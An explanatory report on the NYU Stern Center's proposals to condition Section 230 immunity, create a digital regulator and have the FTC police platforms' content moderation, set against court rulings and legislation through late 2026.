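# The NYU Stern Center's proposals on Section 230 and the Federal Trade Commission

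## Section 230, the FTC and the center before the first proposal

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, a research and advocacy center at New York University's business school, published three linked proposals for how the United States should regulate digital companies. The first, in September 2020, concerned Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post and over decisions to remove posts. The center wanted platforms to earn that protection and wanted a new federal agency to supervise them. In the second, in February 2022, the center asked Congress to have an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), check whether platforms keep their promises about content moderation, meaning their rules and decisions on removing, ranking, labeling or leaving up what users post. In the third, in June 2023, the center extended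 its case for federal oversight to generative AI, software that produces text, images or audio from a prompt.

### The center and its authors

Michael Posner, an Assistant Secretary of State for human rights under Barack Obama, co-founded the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights in 2013. The center describes itself as the first human rights center at a business school, with a "pro-business, high-standards approach". It also says it has "an advocacy agenda", and it uses its research to press for changes in how companies behave.

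Paul M. Barrett wrote the first paper alone and co-wrote the other two. He previously worked as a journalist, spending nearly 20 years at The Wall Street Journal and 12 at Bloomberg Businessweek, according to the center's profile, *Paul M. Barrett*. He joined NYU full time in 2017, according to Poynter, and has since left the center after seven years as its deputy director, according to Lawfare. Lily Warnke, a former fellow at the center, contributed research and analysis to the 2022 paper. Justin Hendrix, chief executive and editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy, co-wrote the 2023 paper.

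Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Open Society Foundations supported the work on all three papers, and the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation also supported the first. Newmark founded Craigslist, a classified-advertising site that has relied on Section 230 in court. This connection is relevant because the first paper recommends keeping the law, with changes.

That paper was the sixth in a series on social media that the center had begun in November 2017. The earlier papers assumed that government should generally not regulate content, because doing so risked official censorship, and that the companies therefore had to govern themselves. Barrett (2020), in *Regulating Social Media*, kept that reasoning but looked for a government role that would not amount to censorship.

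### Two lawsuits and a dilemma

American defamation law distinguishes publishers from distributors. A newspaper that repeats a libel is liable as if it had written the libel. A library or newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that an item was defamatory. In the early 1990s two trial courts in New York had to decide whether an online service was more like a publisher or a distributor.

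*Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, concerned a newsletter available through CompuServe, which sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 forums. One forum carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. The plaintiffs claimed that Rumorville had defamed them and their competing service in April 1990, partly by calling the service a "new start-up scam". An outside firm ran the forum and had its own contract with Rumorville's publisher, who uploaded each issue before CompuServe could see it. For the purposes of its motion, CompuServe did not dispute that the statements were defamatory, but argued that it was a distributor and had known nothing about them. The judge agreed and ruled for CompuServe, writing in a passage that the Congressional Research Service's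 *Section 230* (2024) quotes that it had "no more editorial control" over the newsletter than a library or bookstore would have.

Prodigy, by contrast, sold itself as a family-oriented service and publicly likened itself to a newspaper. Its software screened every posting for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" could delete messages that broke its guidelines. In October 1994 an unidentified user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, and its president, Daniel Porush, of criminal fraud. The firm sued Prodigy, which answered that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand.

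In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the New York Supreme Court, the state's trial court, accepted that the law should generally treat bulletin boards like bookstores. But Ain held that Prodigy had given up that status, writing that its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had exposed it to greater liability than CompuServe.

Ain decided only that Prodigy was a publisher and that the Board Leader was its agent. Barrett describes this as a ruling that Prodigy was liable, a common shorthand that slightly overstates the decision. MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that the ruling opened the way to a trial on whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken sufficient care. The parties then settled, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (2007).

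Even so, the two rulings together gave online services a perverse incentive to leave their forums unmoderated, because a company that tried to clean up its forums risked a publisher's liability for whatever it missed, while one that ignored them kept a bookstore's legal protection. Ain had considered this objection and rejected it, reasoning that customers who wanted a cleaner service would pay enough to cover the extra legal exposure.

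Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wanted Congress to act rather than leave the matter to the market. Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward" on the House floor and proposed to protect services that screen offensive material. The negotiators who reconciled the House and Senate bills wrote that one specific purpose of the provision was to overrule the Prodigy decision.

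Cox also wanted to avoid "a Federal Computer Commission with an army of bureaucrats regulating the Internet". The House version included a clause that would have kept the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, from claiming new authority over the internet under the act, but the negotiators removed it. Section 230 still declares a policy of keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", but that declaration does not stop a later Congress from creating a regulator, as the center asked it to do in 2020.

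### What Section 230 protects, and what it leaves out

Congress passed Section 230 in February 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, whose main target was indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down the act's indecency provisions the following year, but Section 230 remained in force. Its heading in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, reflects the concern raised by the Prodigy case that moderating users' posts could make a service liable for them.

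The law contains two protections. Under subsection (c)(1), courts may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Someone defamed by a Facebook post, for example, can sue its author but not Facebook. A service that is even partly responsible for creating or developing content counts as a provider of it and loses this protection for that content. Under subsection (c)(2), a service is not liable for removing or restricting, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material.

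Courts apply (c)(1) to posts that a platform takes down as well as to posts that it leaves up, so it overlaps with (c)(2) on removals. Since (c)(1) has no good-faith requirement, it is often the more useful defense for removals.

Courts also read (c)(1) broadly from the start. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted advertisements for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran received threats and complained to the company, which took down one advertisement, but a similar one then appeared. Zeran argued that America Online was at least a distributor that had received notice, which would have been enough for liability under the CompuServe reasoning. The federal appeals court rejected the argument and held that Section 230 bars suits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether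 to publish or withdraw something. Congress had meant to protect companies that moderate, and the courts extended that protection to companies that know of a harmful post and leave it up. Most of the later criticism starts from this extension. Barrett gives the example of a man whose former boyfriend allegedly impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than 1,000 men to his home and workplace. Grindr ignored his complaints, and in 2019 it won on Section 230 grounds.

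The statute lists five exceptions:

- Federal criminal law. Prosecutors can charge a platform with a federal crime, though most courts that have considered the point still bar private civil suits that rest on criminal statutes.
- Intellectual property law, including copyright and trademark claims.
- State laws that are consistent with Section 230.
- The federal wiretapping and electronic privacy statute of 1986, and similar state laws.
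- Certain sex trafficking claims, both civil suits and state prosecutions, which Congress added in 2018.

Congress has amended the section only one other time, in 1998, mainly to require providers to tell customers about parental controls. PolicyRisk's copy of the code, current to September 2026, shows no amendment after 2018. An exception to Section 230 only removes a defense. A plaintiff must still identify another law that the platform broke, and much of what people dislike on social media is legal.

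### The FTC and Section 5

One such law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC enforces it across most of the economy. Barrett and Warnke (2022) set out Section 5's two tests in *Enhancing the FTC’s Consumer Protection Authority to Regulate Social Media Companies*.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. The FTC has traditionally looked for financial or physical harm, so the test does not easily fit complaints such as those about political falsehoods.

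A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. "Material" means, roughly, that the point matters to the consumer's decision. Standard examples are a loan with hidden fees and a product warranty that leaves out the most common repairs without saying so. The deception test compares what a company led its customers to believe with what they got, without weighing costs and benefits. For that reason, the center later saw a use for it against platforms that break their own moderation rules.

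Section 230 has no exception for civil suits by the FTC, but the agency has overcome a Section 230 defense when the company helped develop the content. Federal appeals courts ruled for the FTC on that ground against Accusearch in 2009 and LeadClick Media in 2016.

### The First Amendment limit

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, but it does not bind private companies. If Twitter deletes a user's post, the user has no First Amendment claim against Twitter, but Twitter may well have one against a government that orders it to restore the post. The Supreme Court held in 1974 that a newspaper's choice of what to print is protected speech, and some lower courts have applied the principle to search engines and social media sites. Barrett and Warnke agree that the government may not restrict users' lawful speech or interfere with a platform's choices about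 what to host.

First Amendment protection partly overlaps with Section 230. Section 230 usually ends a lawsuit early, and the court does not have to decide whether the post was lawful. A First Amendment defense takes longer because the court must examine the speech, and the defense can fail.

Congress therefore cannot simply order platforms to remove lawful falsehoods or hate speech. The Congressional Research Service noted in a shorter February 2024 briefing that there is disagreement over whether Congress can do so indirectly, by attaching conditions to Section 230. One side argues that the Constitution does not require the immunity, so Congress is free to limit it. The other cites Supreme Court rulings that a condition on a government benefit can violate the First Amendment if it deters protected speech. The legal risk is greatest when the condition favors some content or viewpoints over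 others. Rules about procedure and disclosure carry less risk, and the center's proposals rely heavily on that difference.

### The calls for repeal in 2020

By 2020 Section 230 had little support in national politics. In a poll by Gallup and the Knight Foundation, which helped fund the first paper, 44 percent of respondents trusted technology companies "not much" to make the right decisions about content, and another 40 percent "not at all".

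Joe Biden told The New York Times editorial board in December 2019 that Section 230 "should be revoked, immediately". He complained that platforms left too much up, and especially that Facebook had declined to fact-check inaccurate Trump campaign ads about him. Donald Trump, by contrast, complained that platforms took too much down. After Twitter put warning labels on tweets in which he linked mail-in voting to fraud, Trump signed an executive order on May 28, 2020, and tweeted "REVOKE 230!" Barrett found little evidence that platforms were systematically biased against conservatives, citing two analyses by The Economist and one by a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank.

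Trump's order directed the Commerce Department to ask the FCC for a narrower reading of Section 230. It also told the FTC to review whether platforms were engaging in unfair or deceptive practices. This brought Section 5 into the moderation debate, as a way to act against Twitter, well before the center took it up. Barrett told Forbes that the order was "potentially good politics" but unsound as administrative and constitutional law, in a comment that NYU Stern reprinted. Biden revoked the order in May 2021.

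Repeal would probably have disappointed both Trump, who wanted platforms to remove less, and Biden, who wanted them to moderate more. Platforms that faced lawsuits over their users' posts might have removed far more, or they might have followed the lesson of the Prodigy case and stopped moderating. Facebook, with $71 billion in annual revenue, could afford the litigation, but many smaller sites that host reviews or comments could not. In his paper, published that September, less than two months before the election, Barrett argued for keeping Section 230 and making platforms give something in return.

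## The 2020 report: immunity with conditions and a new agency

In September 2020, Barrett recommended that Congress keep Section 230, amend it so that platforms must accept new duties in exchange for its protection, and create an independent federal Digital Regulatory Agency to enforce those duties.

### The case against repeal

Barrett argued for keeping Section 230 mainly because companies much smaller than Facebook depend on it. Yelp needs it to publish consumer reviews, Vimeo to host users' videos, and Wikipedia to offer entries that volunteers write. Barrett quoted Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, as saying that Facebook doesn't need Section 230 but "the rest of us do."

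Without the law, Barrett expected nervous sites to block more of what users post and to give in to more demands for removal. Some of those demands would be justified, such as complaints about defamation or bullying, but others would come from people trying to silence corporate whistleblowers or activists. Barrett offered no data for this prediction, but recent history gave it some support. Craigslist closed its personal ads section when Congress added the sex trafficking exception in 2018.

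### Immunity as a bargain

The idea of attaching conditions came from Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, and a 2019 report she co-wrote for the Stigler Center, a research center at the University of Chicago's business school. Goodman and her co-authors proposed turning Section 230 into "a quid pro quo benefit". Under this arrangement, called conditional immunity, a platform could either accept extra duties related to content moderation or give up some or all of its legal protection.

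Barrett left the full list of duties to Congress but suggested several:

- Algorithms that select and recommend content must not favor "extreme and unreliable" material to increase user engagement. This came from the Stigler Center report, and the British government had considered something similar.
- Platforms must explain publicly how their moderation works and publish detailed figures on the posts that they remove, rank lower or bar from earning money. Here Barrett built on the PACT Act, a 2020 bill by Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat.
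- Platforms must disclose more about what they promote, to whom, and how their advertising works.
- Platforms must remove posts that their own fact-checkers find demonstrably false. Labeling such posts or ranking them lower would not be enough, though a platform could keep copies in a closed archive for researchers.

Barrett expected even the richest companies to accept the bargain, because refusing would anger users and advertisers. He pointed to #StopHateForProfit, a 2020 campaign in which more than 1,000 companies withheld advertising for varying periods to press platforms, especially Facebook, to curb hate speech. He wrote that it remained to be seen whether the campaign would bring lasting change. Without such public pressure, the bargain works poorly, because the giants can afford to fight lawsuits and are less threatened by them than the small sites that Barrett wanted to protect.

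### The reasonableness standard and the Grindr case

Barrett also adopted a condition that Danielle Citron, then a law professor at Boston University, had developed with Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution. Under this reasonableness standard, subsection (c)(1) would protect only a service "that takes reasonable steps to address unlawful uses of its service". The standard covers only unlawful uses that "clearly create serious harm to others", so it excludes lawful falsehoods and most hate speech. Barrett added that one reasonable step should be an effective procedure for answering users who report harmful content. That would partly reverse *Zeran*, in which America Online kept its immunity even though it knew of the harmful posts.

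A judge would apply the standard before trial, when a platform cites Section 230 in asking the court to dismiss a suit. The judge would assess the platform's overall policies and practices, even if the platform had failed in the case at hand. Courts would define "reasonable" case by case, as they do in negligence law.

In *Herrick v. Grindr*, the dating-app impersonation case, Matthew Herrick claimed that Grindr had designed its service negligently. The trial judge dismissed the claim under Section 230, and the federal appeals court in New York affirmed.

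Under the amended law, Grindr would again ask for dismissal, but the judge would first have to decide whether the fake profiles were an unlawful use that clearly caused serious harm. Herrick's allegation that the profiles sent a stream of strangers to his door would probably be enough. The judge would then examine whether Grindr generally let users report impersonation, acted on the reports, and tried to keep offenders from returning. Grindr's failure to answer Herrick would count as evidence but would not settle the matter. If Grindr usually dealt with such reports properly, it would keep its immunity and Herrick would lose. If it usually ignored them, the suit would go forward, but Herrick would still have to prove that negligent design caused the harm.

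That inquiry is poorly suited to a motion to dismiss, where Citron and Barrett put it. At that stage, a judge normally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and considers little other evidence. Only Grindr knew how it treated users other than Herrick. To assess its overall practices fairly, a court would need internal records and perhaps testimony, which the parties usually exchange later and at much greater expense.

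Defenders of Section 230 object to the standard for this reason. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argued in the 2019 paper *Why Section 230 Is Better Than the First Amendment* that much of the law's value is procedural, because it lets defendants win early and cheaply. Masnick makes the same point in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). Under a reasonableness standard, a small forum with good practices might win only after paying lawyers to prove its practices were good. Congress could reduce the problem by exempting small services or by listing steps that automatically count as reasonable. Barrett proposed neither and wanted the standard to apply to platforms "large and small".

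### Two duties that are hard to keep neutral

Barrett says the government could make immunity conditional without discriminating between viewpoints. Officials could demand only transparency and accountability and, except when enforcing criminal law, avoid dictating what may appear online. The disclosure duties fit that description reasonably well, but two of the other duties do not.

Enforcing the rule on algorithms requires a definition of "extreme", which Barrett left to the new agency. Any definition would have to sort lawful posts by what they advocate, and whether a proposal to abolish the police or end immigration qualified might depend on who ran the agency. Joshua Benton raised this objection in Nieman Lab's *Should the government use Section 230 to force the tech giants* (2020), asking whether readers would trust the Trump administration with that power. He imagined an official deciding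 that a trending #blacklivesmatter hashtag was extreme content. A more neutral rule would restrict ranking by predicted engagement, whatever the subject of the post. It would address the profit motive that Barrett worried about but would also affect harmless material.

Under the fact-checking duty, a platform would have to delete whatever its own fact-checkers find false, so the government would not need an official test of truth. But the law would still push platforms to delete lawful speech based on its content. The duty would also recreate the incentive that Section 230 was meant to remove after the Prodigy ruling, because a platform could avoid having to delete false content by not employing fact-checkers.

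Benton mainly objected to linking such duties to Section 230 at all. If Congress wants platforms to disclose how they moderate, it can pass a disclosure law and fine companies that disobey. Making the loss of immunity the penalty would expose every blog, forum and news site with a comment section to lawsuits that wealthy people could use against their critics. Nieman Lab pointed out that Barrett himself had described how badly small sites would fare without immunity.

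Benton has the better argument on disclosure, because a direct law would achieve the same goal without endangering anyone's immunity. A direct order to remove lawful content would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, which explains the appeal of an optional bargain. Whether making the duty optional would make it constitutional depends on the unsettled question of what conditions the government can attach to benefits. Benton also criticized a proposed journalism fund, to which platforms would contribute part of their revenue. That idea came from the Stigler Center report, and Barrett described it but did not include it in his own list of recommended duties.

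### The Digital Regulatory Agency

Barrett wanted the new agency to have bipartisan leadership, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It would pay its staff enough to attract people with industry experience. It would enforce the new duties but stay out of decisions about individual posts. Barrett did not specify whether the agency or a court would declare that a platform had lost its immunity, and he left open whether the agency should also handle privacy and competition.

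One possible task came from Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called in 2019 for outside bodies to set standards on harmful content. In February 2020 Monika Bickert, its head of content policy, explained how a regulator could measure "prevalence", or how often users view harmful content after moderators have tried to remove it. If a company's prevalence rose above a set threshold, the regulator could increase oversight, require an improvement plan or, after repeated failures, impose fines.

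Facebook already published some figures of this kind, which it estimated by sampling views on its own platform. In August 2020 it reported these rates:

| Type of content | Estimated views per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content | No more than 8 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 6 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation | 5 |

Even a rate as low as 8 views per 10,000 comes to 800,000 for every billion views. A rate also doesn't measure how badly a particular post hurt someone, and the fake profiles of Herrick would barely have affected it. Barrett suspected that Facebook liked the measure because it expected to do better than its competitors. He still thought the idea promising if regulators could check the calculations, since companies might undercount or adjust their definitions. He did not include it in his formal recommendations.

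Barrett acknowledged that Congress could instead give the work to the FCC or to the FTC, which had fined Facebook a record $5 billion over privacy violations in 2019. But he preferred a new body. He cited Philip Verveer, a former official at the FCC and the State Department, who considered the older agencies "encrusted" with bureaucratic custom and with legal interpretations that industry had shaped. Barrett reversed this choice in 2022. His 2020 survey of other proposals included an early version of the later approach. The Transatlantic Working Group, a research project based at the University of Pennsylvania, had suggested that a regulator might apply consumer protection law to platforms that break their own rules.

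Julie Brill, a former FTC commissioner who by then worked for Microsoft, told Barrett that partisanship would paralyze a new agency. She expected it to end up like the Federal Election Commission, "tossed in the winds" of changing politics. Barrett called this a serious concern and conceded that the agency would need rare cooperation in Congress, but he argued that the possibility of failure should not prevent "constructive experimentation" because the current system was not working.

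His example partly supports Brill. He cited the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, as proof that a crisis can produce a new regulator. He said the bureau started well against predatory lenders, but the Trump administration then did its best to disempower it.

### How courts have narrowed the immunity

Since 2020 the courts have changed Section 230 more than Congress has. Much of the dispute concerns algorithmic amplification, in which automated ranking or recommendation spreads a post, rather than a user's search or a chronological feed. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Facebook from claims that it helped the militant group Hamas organize attacks. Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part, reasoning that the plaintiffs were suing over Facebook's own role in bringing terrorists together.

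The Supreme Court could have resolved a similar question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The family of a student killed by Islamic State attackers in Paris in 2015 argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Court declined to rule on Section 230 because the family appeared to have little or no claim under antiterrorism law even if Section 230 did not apply.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia did rule on recommendations. A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok's feed showed her a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 covers only information from someone else. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, where the Supreme Court had weeks earlier treated a platform's curation of its feed as expression protected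 by the First Amendment. *Moody* hinders Barrett's plan by making a government rule against "extreme" recommendations harder to defend, but it also advances the plan, because it helped one court remove immunity for recommendations without any new law.

Other plaintiffs have focused on product design. On April 10, 2026, Massachusetts's highest court allowed the state to sue Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, over features that allegedly addict young people. According to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026), the court reasoned that the alleged harm came from Instagram's design rather than the content of posts. Meta's *Application for Extension of Time* (2026) recounts that the Nevada Supreme Court drew the same distinction.

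In Los Angeles, a young woman won a verdict against Meta and Google for harm to her mental health. Meta then asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

A larger group of cases is before a federal judge in Oakland, California, who has ruled that Section 230 bars some claims about platform features but not others. Meta appealed without waiting for a final judgment. Three Ninth Circuit judges dismissed the appeal on August 10 in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). They held that Section 230 is a defense to liability and does not give a company a right to avoid trial, so a company whose defense is rejected must normally wait until the case ends to appeal. Mion (2026), in *Meta, other companies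 must face thousands of lawsuits*, reported that more than 3,000 suits could proceed and that the court had rejected the companies' Section 230 defense. The second claim is inaccurate because the judges did not decide whether the defense was valid.

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Sophia Cope (2026) warned in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the decision would make early dismissal harder for services "big and small". Trial judges can still dismiss suits early, but a small site can no longer quickly get a wrongful refusal reversed. The decision therefore imposes part of the burden that Goldman and Masnick feared from a reasonableness standard, even though no such standard has been adopted.

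*Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) describes the Oakland trial, which opened in mid-August. Four states claimed that Meta had violated their consumer protection laws, and 29 states brought claims about children's data. The trial ended in a settlement in which Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to change Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*, and the judge approved the deal. In September, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. That case concerned Meta's own statements, and Section 230 protects a platform only from liability for what others say.

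These rulings depend on what the plaintiff is attacking rather than on how well the platform moderates, so they don't amount to conditional immunity. Careful moderation gives a platform no special protection for a harmful design, and a platform can still be immune for posts it ignores. The Ninth Circuit repeated in August that Section 230 bars claims that would require a company to monitor user posts. In 2025 it had ruled for Grindr in a suit by a user who joined the app at 15. Someone in Herrick's position could therefore still lose today, and Citron's standard would still make a difference.

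### The position in late 2026

The Supreme Court may still settle the design question. In August 2026 Meta asked it to review the Nevada ruling (Meta, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026) and the Massachusetts ruling (MLex, *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms*, 2026). A decision for Meta could undo much of what state plaintiffs have won.

Congress has adopted neither the conditions nor the agency. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law. It would use the same leverage as Barrett's plan, but more bluntly. Companies would have to agree to a replacement or lose the protection entirely, and small sites would face the same deadline as Meta.

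Bills on children's safety have advanced further. The House passed a package in June 2026, but it differs from the Senate's approach on whether social media companies should have a "duty of care", according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Such a duty would require companies to take reasonable care to protect young users. Congress would impose it directly, as Benton had recommended for other duties, instead of offering immunity in exchange. A Senate committee has since approved four bills of its own, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

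## The 2022 proposal: FTC oversight of moderation procedures

The center gave up the two main parts of its 2020 design within six months. In March 2021 Barrett and Posner joined John Haigh and Dipayan Ghosh of the Harvard Kennedy School and five other specialists to advise the new Biden administration, according to NYU Stern and Harvard Kennedy School's *New Recommendations to the Biden Administration*. In the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Recommendations to the Biden Administration* (2021), the group still called a stand-alone agency ideal but thought political obstacles would block one in the short term. It recommended a Digital Bureau inside the FTC and said Congress might later make the bureau independent.

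The group also dropped the bargain over Section 230. Platforms would keep their immunity without having to earn it, but Congress would add exceptions for specific kinds of claims. These exceptions came from a Senate bill, the SAFE TECH Act, and included civil rights violations, stalking, targeted harassment, wrongful death and paid advertising. Section 230 would become "an adjunct" to federal oversight, a description Barrett and Warnke repeated in February 2022.

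Barrett gave his reasons in Hendrix's interview *The FTC and Social Media Regulation* (2022). The center had first urged companies to regulate themselves but concluded that they were not doing so vigorously enough. Changing Section 230 would expose platforms to more lawsuits, but it would not put anyone in charge of overseeing the industry. Efforts to change the law were also stuck in Congress, where the two parties wanted opposite changes. The FTC already had the power to police unfair and deceptive practices, and Barrett thought it could in theory start on parts of the plan at once. He considered that very unlikely without new legislation, because court defeats and thin resources had weakened the agency.

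The 2021 group wanted more government control than Barrett and Warnke did a year later in one respect: it would have required companies to draft industry standards with the new bureau, subject to government approval. The standards could have included limits on the prevalence of harmful content, the metric Facebook had promoted. Barrett and Warnke's plan omits these standards and has the FTC check whether each platform follows its own rules.

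### Rules, enforcement and appeals

Barrett and Warnke called the central duty "procedural adequacy." A large platform's moderation system would need clear rules, working enforcement and a way for users to appeal. This duty would apply whatever the rules allowed, and sites such as Gab and Parler could keep their permissive rules. If a platform banned dehumanizing attacks on religious groups and a user in Ethiopia reported one, the FTC could not order the platform to delete the post, and it would not hear the user's appeal. It could ask whether the platform employed enough reviewers who read the post's language, whether anyone had looked at the report, and whether the user could learn and challenge the result.

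If a system fell short, the FTC could open an administrative case or ask a federal court for an injunction and possibly penalties. Congress would have to restore some of the agency's power to recover money in court, which the Supreme Court cut back in April 2021. States could keep applying their own consumer protection laws.

A new Bureau of Digital Services Oversight and Safety would carry out the work. Barrett and Warnke borrowed the name from a House bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Adam Schiff, which provided for a staff of 500 and about $500 million a year. They wanted a similar increase for the FTC, whose total budget was then below $400 million. The new duties would apply only to large platforms, which Congress would define by monthly users, revenue and workforce. This limit removed one objection to the 2020 plan, whose conditions would also have covered small sites.

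The bureau would also enforce disclosure requirements. Platforms would have to explain how their algorithms rank, recommend and remove content, what kinds of content reach large audiences, and what makes it spread. They would also have to keep searchable libraries of advertisements showing who paid for each one. Some data would be public, but data that raised privacy or trade-secret concerns would go only to regulators and approved researchers. Researchers could use this data to tell whether a false story spread because people searched for it or because the platform put it in their feeds.

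Voluntary access for researchers had worked badly. Meta gave them a large dataset through a program called Social Science One, then announced in 2021 that the data contained significant errors. The same year, Meta disabled the accounts of NYU researchers who were studying misinformation in political advertising.

To protect free speech, Congress would forbid the FTC to write moderation rules or take part in decisions about posts. Barrett and Warnke acknowledged that a president might misuse the agency anyway, but did not think this was a reason to withhold the power. The ban would be hard to apply because they also wanted the FTC to ensure that platforms had enough staff and software to uphold their rules. To judge whether a platform has enough, the agency would have to estimate how much prohibited content gets through, and someone must decide which posts break the rules. The FTC could rely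 on the company's own classifications, which the company might adjust in its own favor, or have outsiders review a random sample. Barrett and Warnke did not choose a method.

### Two changes to Section 230

The first change would stop platforms from using Section 230 as a defense against the FTC. It matters most when the agency complains that a platform left up posts it should have caught, since a court might see that as an attempt to hold the platform responsible for users' speech. It matters less in a case about the platform's own false statements.

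The second would add carve-outs for private lawsuits, as in 2021, but only where a plaintiff alleges algorithmic amplification. Barrett and Warnke took this limit from the Protecting Americans Against Dangerous Algorithms Act, a House bill on terrorism claims. A stalker's victim could sue if the platform's software pushed the stalker's post into other people's feeds, but the platform would stay immune if the post sat on a page that people found by searching. Barrett told Hendrix that failing to catch a harmful post was a lesser problem than "blasting it out into everybody's feed". He also conceded that the choice of harms to carve out was somewhat arbitrary.

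The 2022 proposal would probably have been worse than the 2020 plan for Matthew Herrick, whose former boyfriend impersonated him on Grindr. Under the 2020 plan's reasonableness standard, he could have argued that Grindr usually ignored reports of impersonation. Under the 2022 carve-outs, he would first have had to show that Grindr amplified the fake profiles, and it is not obvious that an app amplifies profiles by displaying whoever is nearby.

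### Wyndham and the problem of injury

Barrett and Warnke modeled their proposed use of Section 5 on the FTC's data security cases. Since 2000 the FTC had brought or settled dozens of cases against companies that promised to protect customers' information and then failed to. The agency sued the Wyndham hotel chain after breaches led to millions of dollars in fraudulent card charges. Wyndham argued that weak security was not an "unfair" practice. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled for the FTC, reasoning that a company acts inequitably when it attracts customers with a privacy policy, spends too little to honor it, exposes those customers to financial injury and keeps the profits. Wyndham then settled and agreed to maintain a security program.

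In the proposed analogy, a platform attracts users with a policy against hate speech, spends too little to enforce it, exposes them to what it promised to remove, and keeps the advertising revenue. The example was Facebook, which said publicly that its software found more than 95 percent of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it. In a document that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, the company's own analysts estimated that it acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of the hate speech on Facebook. Both figures can be right. If Facebook removed 30 to 50 of every 1,000 hateful posts, its software could have found all but one or two of those before users reported them, while at least 950 posts stayed up.

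To meet Section 5's unfairness test, Barrett and Warnke argued that users can avoid harmful content only by leaving social media, and that FTC oversight would preserve the benefits of lightly moderated sites because any site could still choose light moderation. Both points are plausible, although users who can block accounts or filter words have more control over what they see than hotel guests have over the hotel's servers.

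Injury is the weak part of the argument. Wyndham's guests had fraudulent charges on their cards, while the harms Barrett and Warnke listed were religious violence, racial discrimination, doubts about elections and damage to public health. Many of the people who suffer these harms never used the platform or relied on its promises, and connecting the harms to a failure of moderation is much harder than tracing a stolen card number. Section 5 also does not let the FTC base an unfairness finding primarily on public policy, and the agency said in a 1980 policy statement that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough. Under current law, exposure to lawful but hateful posts would probably not count as substantial injury unless it led to more concrete harm. Barrett and Warnke saw this difficulty and asked Congress to recognize psychological trauma and the erosion of elections as injuries.

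A deception claim would avoid most of these problems because the FTC would not have to prove injury, only that Facebook misled reasonable users about something important to them. The 95 percent figure is a good candidate for such a claim because many readers would take it to mean that Facebook catches nearly all hate speech, even though the figure is literally true. Barrett and Warnke instead classed inadequate moderation as unfair and reserved deception for failures to disclose. Their case for enforcing promises would have been stronger if it had relied mainly on deception.

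### Platforms that promise less

A company can satisfy a duty to keep its promises by making fewer promises. Barrett and Warnke considered this but wrote that mainstream platforms were "extremely unlikely to eliminate or even significantly roll back" their moderation. Spam, pornography and hate speech would otherwise drive away users and advertisers.

Elon Musk bought Twitter eight months later. In November 2022 the company, which he later renamed X, stopped enforcing its policy against COVID-19 misinformation and restored many accounts it had banned. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. It also stopped scanning automatically for many less serious violations and relied on users to report them. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would miss more harmful material as a result.

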